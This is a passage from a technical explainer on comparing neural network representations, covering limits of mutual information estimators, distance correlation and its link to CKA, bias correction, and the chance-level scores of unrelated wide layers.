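$$\hat I=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(x_i,y_j)}} .$$

The sum in the denominator includes the true partner's term, so the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator. The ratio is therefore at most K and the estimate at most log K, even if the critic matches every pair perfectly. The limit is 6.93 nats for 1,024 pairs and 4.85 nats for 128. Adding data or units does not raise it unless the batch also grows.

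InfoNCE is too low even below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that with any critic its expected value is at most

$$I-\log\Big(1+\frac{e^{I}-1}{K}\Big),$$

with I in nats. If the true value is 6.93 nats and the batch has 1,024 pairs, InfoNCE can average no more than 6.24. Ryu and colleagues add one more possible answer to the matching task, that none of the candidates is the partner. This forces the critic to learn the density ratio itself instead of an arbitrary multiple of it. Averaging the log of the learned ratio over true pairs gives an estimate with much less bias, but no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

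### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a better bound cannot avoid this kind of limit. Suppose a procedure takes n samples and, for every distribution, gives a value no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any n of at least 50, it gives a value of at most 2 ln n + 5 with probability at least 0.96. For 1,024 samples, this limit is 18.9 nats. A related theorem for KL divergence gives a smaller maximum, ln n.

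The proof uses distributions whose samples usually look the same. Suppose each of n inputs puts a network in a different state. The network might have an unlimited number of states, or only a fixed multiple of n², since n draws from that many would rarely include a repeat. In the second case, the entropy of its state is at most 2 ln n plus a constant, which also limits its mutual information with any other variable. A procedure that must not overestimate mutual information in either case therefore can't return a value above that limit, even if the network has unlimited states.

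An estimator can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming something about the distribution or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos give up the guarantee in their "difference of entropies" estimator. They fit one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss tends to overstate the entropy it estimates, so the difference can be too high or too low.

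### A true value of 20 nats

Suppose two noisy networks each have a ten-unit layer, their activations are jointly Gaussian, and all ten canonical correlations are 0.991. Each contributes 2 nats, so the true mutual information is 20 nats. With 1,024 inputs, a researcher could get the following:

| Estimator | Highest possible value, nats | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binning, ten bins per unit | 6.93 | Close to 6.93, as for unrelated networks |
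| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 7.51 | Below 7.51 |
| MINE | No limit | Too low if the critic learns little, too high if it overfits |
| InfoNCE, one batch of 1,024 | 6.93 | Below 6.93 |
| InfoNCE, batches of 128 | 4.85 | Below 4.85 |
| Gaussian formula | No limit | About 20.05, give or take 0.1 |

Binning would need at least 485 million inputs to reach 20 nats, and the nearest-neighbour estimator would need about 270 million. The Gaussian formula needs only 1,024 because it assumes the distribution is Gaussian, which leaves only the covariances to estimate. If the distribution isn't Gaussian, the result can be badly wrong.

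Even the Gaussian formula fails if all 20 nats come from a single canonical correlation. That correlation would differ from 1 by about two parts in a billion billion, so double-precision arithmetic would round it to 1 and the formula would return infinity. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that an error of one millionth in a correlation makes values above about 6.6 nats unreliable.

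### Tests with known true values

McAllester and Stratos tested the estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps and received 128 new pairs at every step. The results are in nats:

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

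These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each estimator's settings to get as close as possible to the true value. The difference-of-entropies estimator also used a Gaussian model, which was correct for this data, but it did just as well with a logistic model, which was not. *InfoBridge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for true values from 10 to 80 nats in 20 to 160 dimensions. With 100,000 training samples, MINE and InfoNCE did not estimate the high values accurately. The paper's own method, which learns random processes connecting the two variables, came closest.

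For wide layers, the accuracy of an estimate can depend more on how many directions the two networks share than on how many units they have. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, drew ten correlated pairs of Gaussian variables and passed each side through its own fixed random network, producing two 500-dimensional representations. When the true mutual information was 4 bits (2.8 nats), InfoNCE and SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the scores in the log term, both recovered it from fewer than 500 paired samples. At 8 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 levelled off near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE's estimate rose far above the true value as the sample grew. A variant of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal codes and penalises detailed ones remained accurate.

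The same 4 bits of mutual information were much harder to estimate when Abdelaleem and colleagues spread them over more directions. With ten directions, each pair of variables had a correlation of about 0.65. With 500, the correlation was only 0.11, and InfoNCE's estimate stayed well below 4 bits even with about 100,000 paired samples. Whether InfoNCE would work on two real layers therefore depends on how many weak relations they share, which the researcher usually does not know.

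Abdelaleem and colleagues give a way to detect unreliable estimates. They split the sample into one to ten equal parts, estimate the mutual information from each part, and plot the average against the number of parts. If the averages lie on a straight line, they extrapolate the line to an infinite sample. Otherwise, they report that the estimate failed. They tested this on 16,384 pairs of noisy 784-pixel images that shared only which digit they showed. The true mutual information was 3.3 bits, and the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. However, a critic that is too simple can also produce a straight line, so a straight line does not prove that the estimate is accurate.

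Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators and found that none was best in every setting. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than MINE and InfoNCE and needed far less computation. When the variables had many dimensions and high mutual information, an estimator based on diffusion models did better. But in one test on 64-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true value of 128 nats, this estimator gave about 100 nats, and only 50 after an invertible function made each variable's distribution uniform. An invertible map may therefore change the estimate even though it leaves the true mutual information unchanged.

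In their test most similar to comparing networks, they fed a trained image network pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs that shared only class information, up to 2.3 nats, and ran the estimators on its representations. With 16 dimensions, Kraskov and colleagues' estimator was within 0.01 nats at every level tested, and MINE and InfoNCE were within 0.03. With 512 dimensions, MINE and InfoNCE were still within 0.05, while the nearest-neighbour methods did not finish in the time allowed. These results are good, but the problem was easy because ten class labels are much simpler than everything two layers might share, and all the true values were small.

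### Compressing the activations first

The neural estimators failed completely on the raw pixels of the same photographs. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even estimators that could in principle learn to compress it themselves.

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) compresses each variable with an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a short code, and applies a conventional estimator to the codes. This works if the data have few underlying dimensions. But each code keeps the information used to rebuild its own layer, which may not be what that layer shares with another. Suppose two 100-unit layers share only one direction, which accounts for 0.1% of the variance in each. A ten-number code would probably drop that direction, and the mutual information between the codes would be close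 to zero.

*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) estimates mutual information by learning a code of each variable that helps predict the other. If a code of Y leaves more uncertainty about X than Y does, replacing Y with the code lowers the mutual information by that difference. Compression therefore cannot raise the true value, but an estimator can still overestimate the mutual information between the codes. The amount of information lost may also differ between pairs of networks, which can change how the pairs rank.

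Sliced mutual information avoids high dimensions by averaging the mutual information between random one-dimensional projections of the two representations. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average reaches its maximum easily, can miss increases in dependence and gives higher values to redundant signals than to informative ones. It is therefore risky for comparing layers, because a layer may repeat the same signal in many units.

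### Comparisons an estimate can support

The most defensible use of mutual information estimates is to rank pairs of networks with one fixed estimator. The inputs, batch size, critic, critic training and any added noise or compression should be the same for every pair. Differences between pairs should also be larger than the variation between subsamples and between training runs of the critic.

The values must also lie well below the ceiling. With batches of 1,024 and an ideal critic, InfoNCE can give at most 1.00 nats for a pair whose true mutual information is 1 nat, and at most 2.98 for a pair at 3 nats, which preserves almost all of the difference between them. For pairs at 8 and 20 nats, the upper limits are 6.64 and 6.93, so a true difference of 12 nats shrinks to about 0.3, which errors in training the critic could easily hide or reverse.

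Even with a fixed estimator, one pair of representations can still get a higher estimate than another because the distribution of its activations is easier to handle, as in the test where a true value of 128 nats was estimated as 100 or 50. For continuous activations, replacing each unit's values with their ranks and mapping the ranks to a standard normal distribution partly corrects this. The mapping leaves the mutual information essentially unchanged and gives every unit the same distribution, but groups of units can still have different joint distributions.

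InfoNCE can also support a claim that two networks share at least a certain amount of information, if the researcher trains the critic on some inputs and evaluates it on others. An average of 5 nats over many new batches is good evidence that the true value is at least about 5. The estimate does not show how much higher the true value is, so it can't establish that one pair of networks shares twice as much information as another. Estimates from two papers are also not comparable if one used batches of 128 and the other used batches of 1,024.

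## How does distance correlation compare two representations?

Unlike the estimators of mutual information, distance correlation needs no bins, trained critic or assumptions about how activations are distributed. Researchers compute it directly from the distances between inputs. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced it as a test of whether two sets of measurements are independent. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) describes distance correlation and CKA as among the most widely used scores for comparing networks, and extends both to several scales and layers.

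### The calculation

The first step is to compute the distance between every pair of inputs within each network. Let $a_{kl}$ be the Euclidean distance between rows k and l of the first activation table, and $b_{kl}$ the distance between the same rows of the second. Each set of distances forms a representational similarity matrix.

The second step centres each matrix. From every distance, one subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix:

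$$A_{kl}=a_{kl}-\bar a_{k\cdot}-\bar a_{\cdot l}+\bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Every row and column of A then sums to zero. A positive entry means that two inputs are further apart than expected from their average distances to all the inputs. The same operation turns the distances $b_{kl}$ into a matrix B.

The squared distance covariance is the average product of matching entries, and dividing by the corresponding values for each network with itself gives the squared distance correlation:

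$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}B_{kl},\qquad \mathrm{dCor}^2(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,X)\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(Y,Y)}}.$$

Suppose each network has one unit. For five inputs, the first unit's activations are x = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), and the second unit's are their squares, y = (4, 1, 0, 1, 4). The first unit's activation completely determines the second's, but their Pearson correlation is zero because y falls as x goes from −2 to 0 and rises by the same amount as x goes from 0 to 2. Linear CKA between two single units is the square of their Pearson correlation, so it is also zero.

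The distances from the first input to all five are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first network, with a mean of 2. The mean of the whole matrix is 1.6, so the first entry of A is 0 − 2 − 2 + 1.6 = −2.4. The full centred matrices are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-2.4&-0.8&0.4&1.2&1.6\\-0.8&-1.2&0&0.8&1.2\\0.4&0&-0.8&0&0.4\\1.2&0.8&0&-1.2&-0.8\\1.6&1.2&0.4&-0.8&-2.4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}-2.24&1.36&1.76&1.36&-2.24\\1.36&-1.04&-0.64&-1.04&1.36\\1.76&-0.64&-2.24&-0.64&1.76\\1.36&-1.04&-0.64&-1.04&1.36\\-2.24&1.36&1.76&1.36&-2.24\end{pmatrix}.$$

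The average product of matching entries is 0.448, and the average squared entry is 1.216 for A and 2.330 for B. The squared distance correlation is therefore 0.448/√(1.216 × 2.330), or 0.27, and the distance correlation is 0.52.

Papers use the name "distance correlation" for both a squared quantity and its square root. Székely and colleagues mean the square root, while Khandait and Gerken mean the squared version. *Is Distance Correlation Robust?* (Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2024) also uses the squared version, leaving out the root so that distance covariance has the same units as ordinary covariance. A reported score of 0.5 would therefore be 0.25 under the other convention if it is the square root, or 0.71 if it is the squared version. The squared version is the one to compare with CKA because of how the two are mathematically related.

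### Why zero means independence

As the number of randomly drawn inputs grows, the distance correlation score approaches its population value. Székely and colleagues prove that this value is zero only if the two networks' activations are independent, provided the average distances are finite. Pearson correlation has no such guarantee. *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010) plots several kinds of dependence for which Pearson correlation is essentially zero and distance correlation is not.

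The proof rests on a second definition of distance covariance, which uses waves instead of distances. For any vector t, the wave $e^{i\langle t,X\rangle}$ combines the cosine and sine of a weighted sum of the first network's units. Its average over inputs, $f_X(t)$, is called the characteristic function of X. Let $f_Y(s)$ be the same for the second network, and let $f_{XY}(t,s)$ be the average product of the two waves. Then

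$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{c_pc_q}\int\frac{|f_{XY}(t,s)-f_X(t)f_Y(s)|^2}{|t|^{1+p}\,|s|^{1+q}}\,dt\,ds,$$

where p and q are the numbers of units and $c_p$ and $c_q$ are constants. The difference inside the bars is the covariance between a wave of X and a wave of Y. If X and Y are independent, all these covariances are zero. If X and Y are dependent, at least some of the covariances are not zero, because characteristic functions determine a distribution completely. Squaring prevents positive and negative covariances from cancelling, so the integral is positive.

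In the five-point example, a cosine wave with a period of 4 turns x into (−1, 0, 1, 0, −1). These values have a correlation of −0.96 with y, even though x is uncorrelated with y. A sine wave of y with a long enough period is nearly proportional to y, so the integral includes pairs of waves that are strongly correlated.

An integral identity connects the waves to distances. Weighting 1 − cos⟨t,x⟩ by $1/|t|^{1+p}$ and integrating over all t gives a multiple of |x|, the length of x. Székely and colleagues use this identity to prove that the integral above, computed with sample characteristic functions, equals the simple average of products.

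Their weight is so large for very slow waves that its integral is infinite. If the integral were finite, shrinking all the activations by a common factor would make the normalised score for two single units approach their squared Pearson correlation. Then x and x² could score near zero merely because both networks had small activations.

The guarantee is less useful for comparing networks than for testing two unknown variables, because two networks that receive the same inputs are rarely independent. It also applies only to the population value. In a finite sample, even unrelated representations almost always score above zero.

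### What a score of 1 requires

In a sample, distance correlation is 1 only if one network's points are a rotated or reflected, shifted and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. The proof starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the ratio can reach 1 only if A = εB for some number ε. Undoing the centring gives

$$a_{kl}=\varepsilon\,b_{kl}+d_k+d_l,$$

where $d_k$ depends only on input k. When k = l, both distances are zero, so $d_k$ must be zero too. All the distances in one network are therefore ε times those in the other, which means that the two sets of points have the same shape.

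These are the changes that leave distance correlation the same for any pair of networks. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, note that replacing each coordinate's values with their ranks can change the score, even though it preserves their order. Like distance correlation, linear CKA reaches 1 only when the shapes of the two representations match. However, linear CKA is zero whenever no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other, while distance correlation can still be positive in that case.

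Székely and colleagues also describe a version that is invariant to any invertible linear map. It first transforms each network's activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Like mean canonical correlation, this version gives almost any two networks a score of 1 if each has n − 1 units for n inputs.

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible map, but distance correlation falls if the map distorts distances. Cubing the five values of x gives (−8, −1, 0, 1, 8), from which one can recover x exactly. The mutual information between x and its cube is ln 5, the highest value possible for five inputs, but the squared distance correlation is 0.86. The toy networks give larger differences:

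| Compared with network A | Mutual information, nats | Linear CKA | Squared distance correlation | Distance correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B or C: units exchanged or axes rotated | 1.39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: unit 2 stretched fourfold | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| A with the dog and truck rows exchanged | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Distance correlation ranks the three comparisons in the same order as linear CKA, while mutual information cannot distinguish them. Distance correlation gives much higher values than linear CKA, especially in the last row.

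### Distance correlation as a form of CKA

CKA works with any kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and meets certain mathematical conditions. The linear version uses dot products. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that distance covariance belongs to the same family. Their kernel compares the distance between two inputs z and z′ with their distances from a fixed point $z_0$:

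$$k(z,z')=\tfrac12\big(|z-z_0|+|z'-z_0|-|z-z'|\big).$$

The numerator of CKA is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that with this kernel, squared distance covariance is four times the HSIC.

The first two terms of the kernel each depend on only one of the inputs, so subtracting row and column means removes them and leaves −½ times the centred distances for each network. Multiplying two such matrices gives a factor of ¼, which accounts for the four in the theorem. Normalising the score cancels this factor, so CKA with this kernel equals the squared distance correlation for any choice of $z_0$.

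Statisticians had noticed the resemblance earlier but could not establish the link. The standard theorem that connects kernels with weighted waves requires the weight to have a finite integral, but the weight in distance covariance has an infinite one. The theorem also covers only kernels that stay the same when both inputs shift together. Sejdinovic and colleagues avoided the problem by using a kernel defined relative to a fixed point.

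Linear CKA comes from the same calculation with squared distances, because centring them and multiplying by −½ gives the dot products of the centred activations. Both scores belong to a family that Székely and colleagues define by raising every distance to a power α, with α = 1 for distance correlation and α = 2 for linear CKA. When α is strictly between 0 and 2, the population value is zero only if the representations are independent, but at α = 2 it can also be zero when they are dependent. In the five-point example, the squared score is 0.46 for α = 0.5, 0.27 for α = 1 and 0 for α = 2.

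No member of this family is the natural choice for every purpose. Sejdinovic and colleagues find that other exponents and kernels can detect dependence more reliably than plain distances, so they are worth trying in a test of independence. But a kernel that detects weak dependence well won't necessarily give the most useful ranking of similar networks.

### When the two scores differ

Squared distance correlation and linear CKA give similar scores when two Gaussian units are linearly related. Székely and colleagues derive an exact formula for distance correlation in this case. At a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the squared distance correlation is 0.21 and linear CKA is 0.25. The unsquared distance correlation is always between 0.89 and 1 times the absolute Pearson correlation.

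The scores differ more when a few directions have most of the variance. Network A's centred distance matrix combines three patterns over the four pictures: animals against vehicles (weight 6.47), smaller against larger (2.47), and the cat and truck against the dog and car (1.53). In linear CKA, the first two have weights of 16 and 4, and the third has none. Network D's strongest pattern is smaller against larger, which is A's second strongest. This mismatch lowers distance correlation less than linear CKA because the weights in distance correlation are more even.

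The third pattern explains the high score after the dog and truck rows are exchanged. The exchange makes it the strongest pattern in the altered table, and it contributes somewhat to the distance correlation. Linear CKA does not detect this pattern because no weighted sum of A's units separates the cat and truck from the dog and car. The pattern is present in the distances because a distance is not the sum of the differences on each unit. The cat differs from the truck by 4 on one unit and 2 on the other, but their distance is 4.47. Squared distances do add up across units (16 + 4 = 20), so the pattern disappears when they are used instead.

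In wide layers, this sensitivity to nonlinear relations can mostly disappear. If many directions have similar variance, the distances between different inputs are nearly equal, so distance is almost a linear function of squared distance. For example, if all the squared distances lie between 90 and 110, the distances lie between 9.49 and 10.49, and the square root differs from a straight line by only about 1% of that range. The bias-corrected versions of the two scores therefore nearly agree.

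Experiments on trained networks also suggest that using a nonlinear kernel often changes the results little. Kornblith and colleagues compared linear CKA with a version that uses a Gaussian kernel, whose bandwidth determines how much small distances count relative to large ones, and got similar results in most of their experiments. They did not test the distance kernel, but it detects nonlinear relations as the Gaussian kernel does, and it doesn't require choosing a bandwidth.

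A large gap between squared distance correlation and linear CKA is therefore worth investigating. It may come from a nonlinear relation between the layers, a few high-variance directions, a handful of extreme inputs or, as in the toy example, too few inputs.

### The bias-corrected estimator

The ordinary calculation includes each input's distance from itself, which is always zero. After centring, the diagonal entries of both matrices are therefore negative or zero, so their products add to the score. In the five-point example, the products of matching entries sum to 15.04 on the diagonal and −3.84 elsewhere, for a total of 11.2.

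Székely and Rizzo correct for this with a different way of centring, called U-centring. It sets the diagonal to zero and changes the divisors:

$$\tilde A_{kl}=a_{kl}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j}a_{kj}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i}a_{il}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\qquad(k\neq l).$$

The corrected estimate of squared distance covariance is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{k\neq l}\tilde A_{kl}\tilde B_{kl}.$$

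For more than three randomly drawn inputs, the corrected estimate's average over repeated samples equals the population value. Dividing the estimate by the square root of the product of the two networks' corrected values gives the bias-corrected distance correlation. This ratio removes most of the upward bias, but it is not exactly unbiased because its denominator is also an estimate. Székely and Rizzo developed the method to define partial distance correlation, which adjusts for a third variable.

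The corrected score runs from −1 to 1 and is comparable to the squared distance correlation, not its square root. A negative value usually means that the sample gives no evidence of similarity beyond chance. It doesn't mean that the two representations are opposites.

For the five points, the corrected score is −0.41. If x takes its five values equally often in the population, the true squared value is 0.27. The estimate is far too low because correcting the bias does not remove the random error of a tiny sample. If each of the five pairs occurs twenty times, giving 100 inputs, the corrected score is 0.25. For network A and its copy with the dog and truck rows exchanged, the correction changes the score from 0.51 to −0.77, so the high score was no evidence of agreement.

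CKA needs a similar correction. Klabunde and colleagues report that recent work stresses using a debiased HSIC, especially when a layer has more units than there are inputs. If only one of CKA and distance correlation is corrected, their scores could differ for reasons unrelated to the kernels.

### Cost and extreme inputs

The time and memory needed for distance correlation grow with the square of the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, each distance matrix has 100 million entries and takes up 0.8 gigabytes at double precision; with 100,000 inputs, it takes up 80 gigabytes. The second form of the linear CKA formula avoids these matrices by comparing units instead of inputs, so its time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. Distance correlation has a comparable shortcut for two single units but not for whole layers. For layers, a researcher can average the corrected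 distance covariances over many random batches, which keeps them unbiased, and normalise at the end.

Large distances influence the score most. Suppose one unit gives four inputs the values 0, 1, 10 and 11, and a unit in another network gives them 1, 0, 10 and 11. The squared distance correlation is 0.99, even though the first two values are swapped. Kornblith and colleagues point out that Euclidean distances depend mainly on a layer's largest principal components. A high score is therefore better evidence that two networks arrange inputs similarly overall than that their arrangements match in fine detail.

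A single extreme input can dominate the distance correlation. Leyder and colleagues prove that moving one data point far enough away in both variables brings the score arbitrarily close to 1, even if the variables were originally independent. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) illustrates the problem with 99,999 ordinary Gaussian points and one outlier.

However, the outlier has to be very far away. Leyder and colleagues show that a point at distance s from the rest adds about 4s²/n² to the squared distance covariance. For two unrelated Gaussian units and 1,000 inputs, one input would have to lie about 320 standard deviations from the mean in both networks to raise the squared score to 0.5. With 100,000 inputs, the distance rises to about 32,000 standard deviations. Linear CKA is much more vulnerable, reaching 0.5 at about 49 and 490 standard deviations, respectively.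 This fits another result by Leyder and colleagues, that α = 1 is the largest exponent for which a very small share of contaminated data always has a limited effect.

An input that is extreme in only one network instead lowers the distance correlation and hides real agreement. For example, if two Gaussian units are identical on 999 inputs, but one more input is 320 standard deviations from the mean in one network and average in the other, the squared distance correlation falls from 1 to about 0.7.

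Leyder and colleagues recommend transforming each variable with a bounded, one-to-one function before computing the distances. Because the function is one-to-one, a population value of zero still means independence. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* does this by centring each variable on its median, dividing by a robust measure of spread and applying the tanh function. However, transforming each unit of a network this way makes the score depend on the choice of axes, so rotated copies of the same representation might no longer score 1. A simpler check that keeps the score invariant to rotation is to remove the few inputs furthest from the mean in either network and recompute the score.

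## How high do unrelated representations score?

Linear CKA and distance correlation both start at zero, but two unrelated networks can score 0.8 or more. The chance score depends on the number of units in the layers, the number of inputs and the number of layers searched. Larger models usually have more and wider layers, so similarity can appear to rise with model size even if the networks have nothing in common.

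### The chance level of linear CKA

Suppose two layers each have d units, and every activation is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited inputs, their linear CKA would be zero. With n inputs it is positive, because CKA adds up squares. Its numerator, $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, has one term for each of the d² pairs of units. Each pair has a small accidental covariance, which may be positive or negative, but its square is always positive. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a result from which it follows that each term averages n − 1, so the numerator averages (n − 1)d². For two layers of the same width, the denominator averages about (n − 1)d(n + d). Dividing one by the other gives

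$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{(n-1)\,d^2}{(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.80. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an almost identical approximation from statistics, where linear CKA is known by its older name, the RV coefficient. If the layers differ in width, the chance level is the geometric mean of the values for each width, for example 0.59 for layers of 768 and 4,096 units. For two layers of 4,096 units, getting the chance level below 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

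Width also inflates the scores of related networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two layers share part of their signal, their sample CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value. If the true value is c, the calculation above extends to (nc + d)/(n + d), which is an average of c and 1 weighted by the number of inputs, n, and the number of units, d. With 1,024 inputs, two 256-unit layers with a true CKA of 0.5 would score 0.60, well below the two unrelated layers of 4,096 units.

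Units in trained networks are correlated and have unequal variances, which lowers the chance level. If the variances along a layer's principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the formula still holds for Gaussian data after replacing d with an effective number of dimensions,

$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

D equals d if all the variances are equal. If one component has half of the total variance, D is below 4 however many units the layer has, and the chance level with 1,024 inputs is below 0.004. So d/(n + d) is an upper limit, and a trained layer's chance level may be far below it. Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures to compare image networks within two families whose members differ only in width. The score a pair could reach by chance rose with the combined width of its layers, with a correlation of 0.88.

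For unrelated layers, mean canonical correlation rises to 1 as the number of units, d, approaches the number of inputs, n. When d exceeds n, at most n − 1 of the correlations can differ from zero, so the average over all d units falls to about n/d. Gröger and colleagues observed this peak and decline in random data. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would score about 0.25, compared with about 1 for layers of 1,024 units.

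### Distances in wide layers

Uncorrected distance correlation has a higher chance level than CKA. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* (2017) reports a 2013 proof by Székely and Rizzo that the sample value approaches 1 as the number of dimensions in both representations grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. *Discovering and Deciphering Relationships Across Disparate Data Modalities* (2016) notes that this happens even for independent Gaussian data.

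Unrelated wide layers can have a distance correlation close to 1 because the distances between inputs are nearly all the same in each layer. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d squared differences, and as d grows, the sum varies less relative to its size. With 4,096 independent units of variance 1, the distance between two inputs averages 90.5, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Suppose all the distances between n different inputs were exactly c. Centring the distance matrix would then leave −c(1 − 1/n) on the diagonal and c/n everywhere else. The other network's centred matrix would have the same form with a different c. The two matrices would differ only by a positive factor, so the distance correlation would be 1, entirely because every input is at distance zero from itself in both networks.

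For wide Gaussian layers one can also work out how fast this happens. The average distance is about √(2d), so the self-distances add about 2d/n to the squared distance covariance and to each network's own value. The variation in the other distances adds about ½ to each network's own value but nothing, on average, to the covariance. The expected squared distance correlation is therefore about

$$\frac{2d/n}{2d/n+\tfrac12}=\frac{4d}{n+4d}.$$

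This is the chance level that linear CKA has for layers four times as wide.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours behaves very differently. This score takes each input's k nearest neighbours in both representations and averages the share that the two sets have in common. If the representations are unrelated, any other input has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among the k neighbours in the second network. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), as Gröger and colleagues prove, and neither the number of units nor their distribution affects it. With 1,024 inputs, the chance levels are:

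| Units in each layer | Linear CKA | Squared distance correlation, uncorrected | Mutual 10-nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The neighbour score depends on k, the number of neighbours, and its chance level is 0.10 when k is 100. Researchers can use the same k for every pair of networks, but the width of a layer is fixed by the model.

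When one layer is narrow and the other very wide, the true value can be misleadingly low. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* also reports that for Gaussian data, the population distance correlation tends to zero as one representation gets wider while the other's width stays fixed. Linear CKA behaves the same way. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent units of equal variance, and ten of them are copies of the ten units in another layer. The population CKA is √(10/4,096), or 0.05, even though the wide layer contains everything in the narrow one. Bias correction doesn't help, because it removes estimation error and here the population value itself is low.

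### What debiasing removes

Statisticians noticed the bias in distance correlation early. *Rejoinder* (2009), a reply to comments on distance covariance, credits the commentator Cope with observing that the bias can be substantial and grows with dimension. Cope was thinking of genomics, where datasets often have many measurements but few samples. The reply proposed an unbiased estimator, a forerunner of the U-centred estimator.

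U-centring removes the diagonal entries, which make unrelated wide layers look alike. The bias-corrected scores average exactly zero over every possible shuffle of one network's rows, at any width. Debiased CKA applies the same centring to dot products instead of distances.

The corrected score also varies very little by chance. *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) shows that for independent representations, a simple transformation of the score approaches a Student t distribution as the dimension grows. For n inputs, the distribution has about n(n − 3)/2 degrees of freedom, or roughly 520,000 for 1,024 inputs. Two unrelated wide layers would score within about 0.003 of zero 95% of the time. A score of 0.01 would be highly statistically significant but would indicate very little similarity.

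Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe tested debiasing on CKA by comparing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, and the geometric-mean formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The fMRI recordings, which measure blood flow in small volumes of the brain, covered 720 pictures. The MEG recordings, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854. For each recording they calculated CKA three times, once with the network and brain responses correctly matched by picture, once with the matching shuffled, and once with random numbers in place of the brain data.

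Ordinary CKA was high even for random numbers. Correct pairing raised it only slightly above shuffled pairing for fMRI, and not at all for MEG. Without the shuffled control, a researcher would have concluded that both networks resembled the brain and that the resemblance grew in later layers. Debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was small but positive for fMRI, and earlier visual areas matched earlier network layers while later areas matched later ones, as previous studies had found. It was zero for MEG, but this may reflect noisy recordings rather than a real absence of similarity, because Murphy and colleagues tried only one way of cleaning the MEG data.

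In the fMRI data, shuffling the correct pairing lowered ordinary CKA by an amount roughly equal to the debiased score. The ordinary score therefore included the real agreement, but on top of a much larger chance level.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks should match, so they score every pair and report the highest result. This inflates the score in a second way. Two ten-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2.

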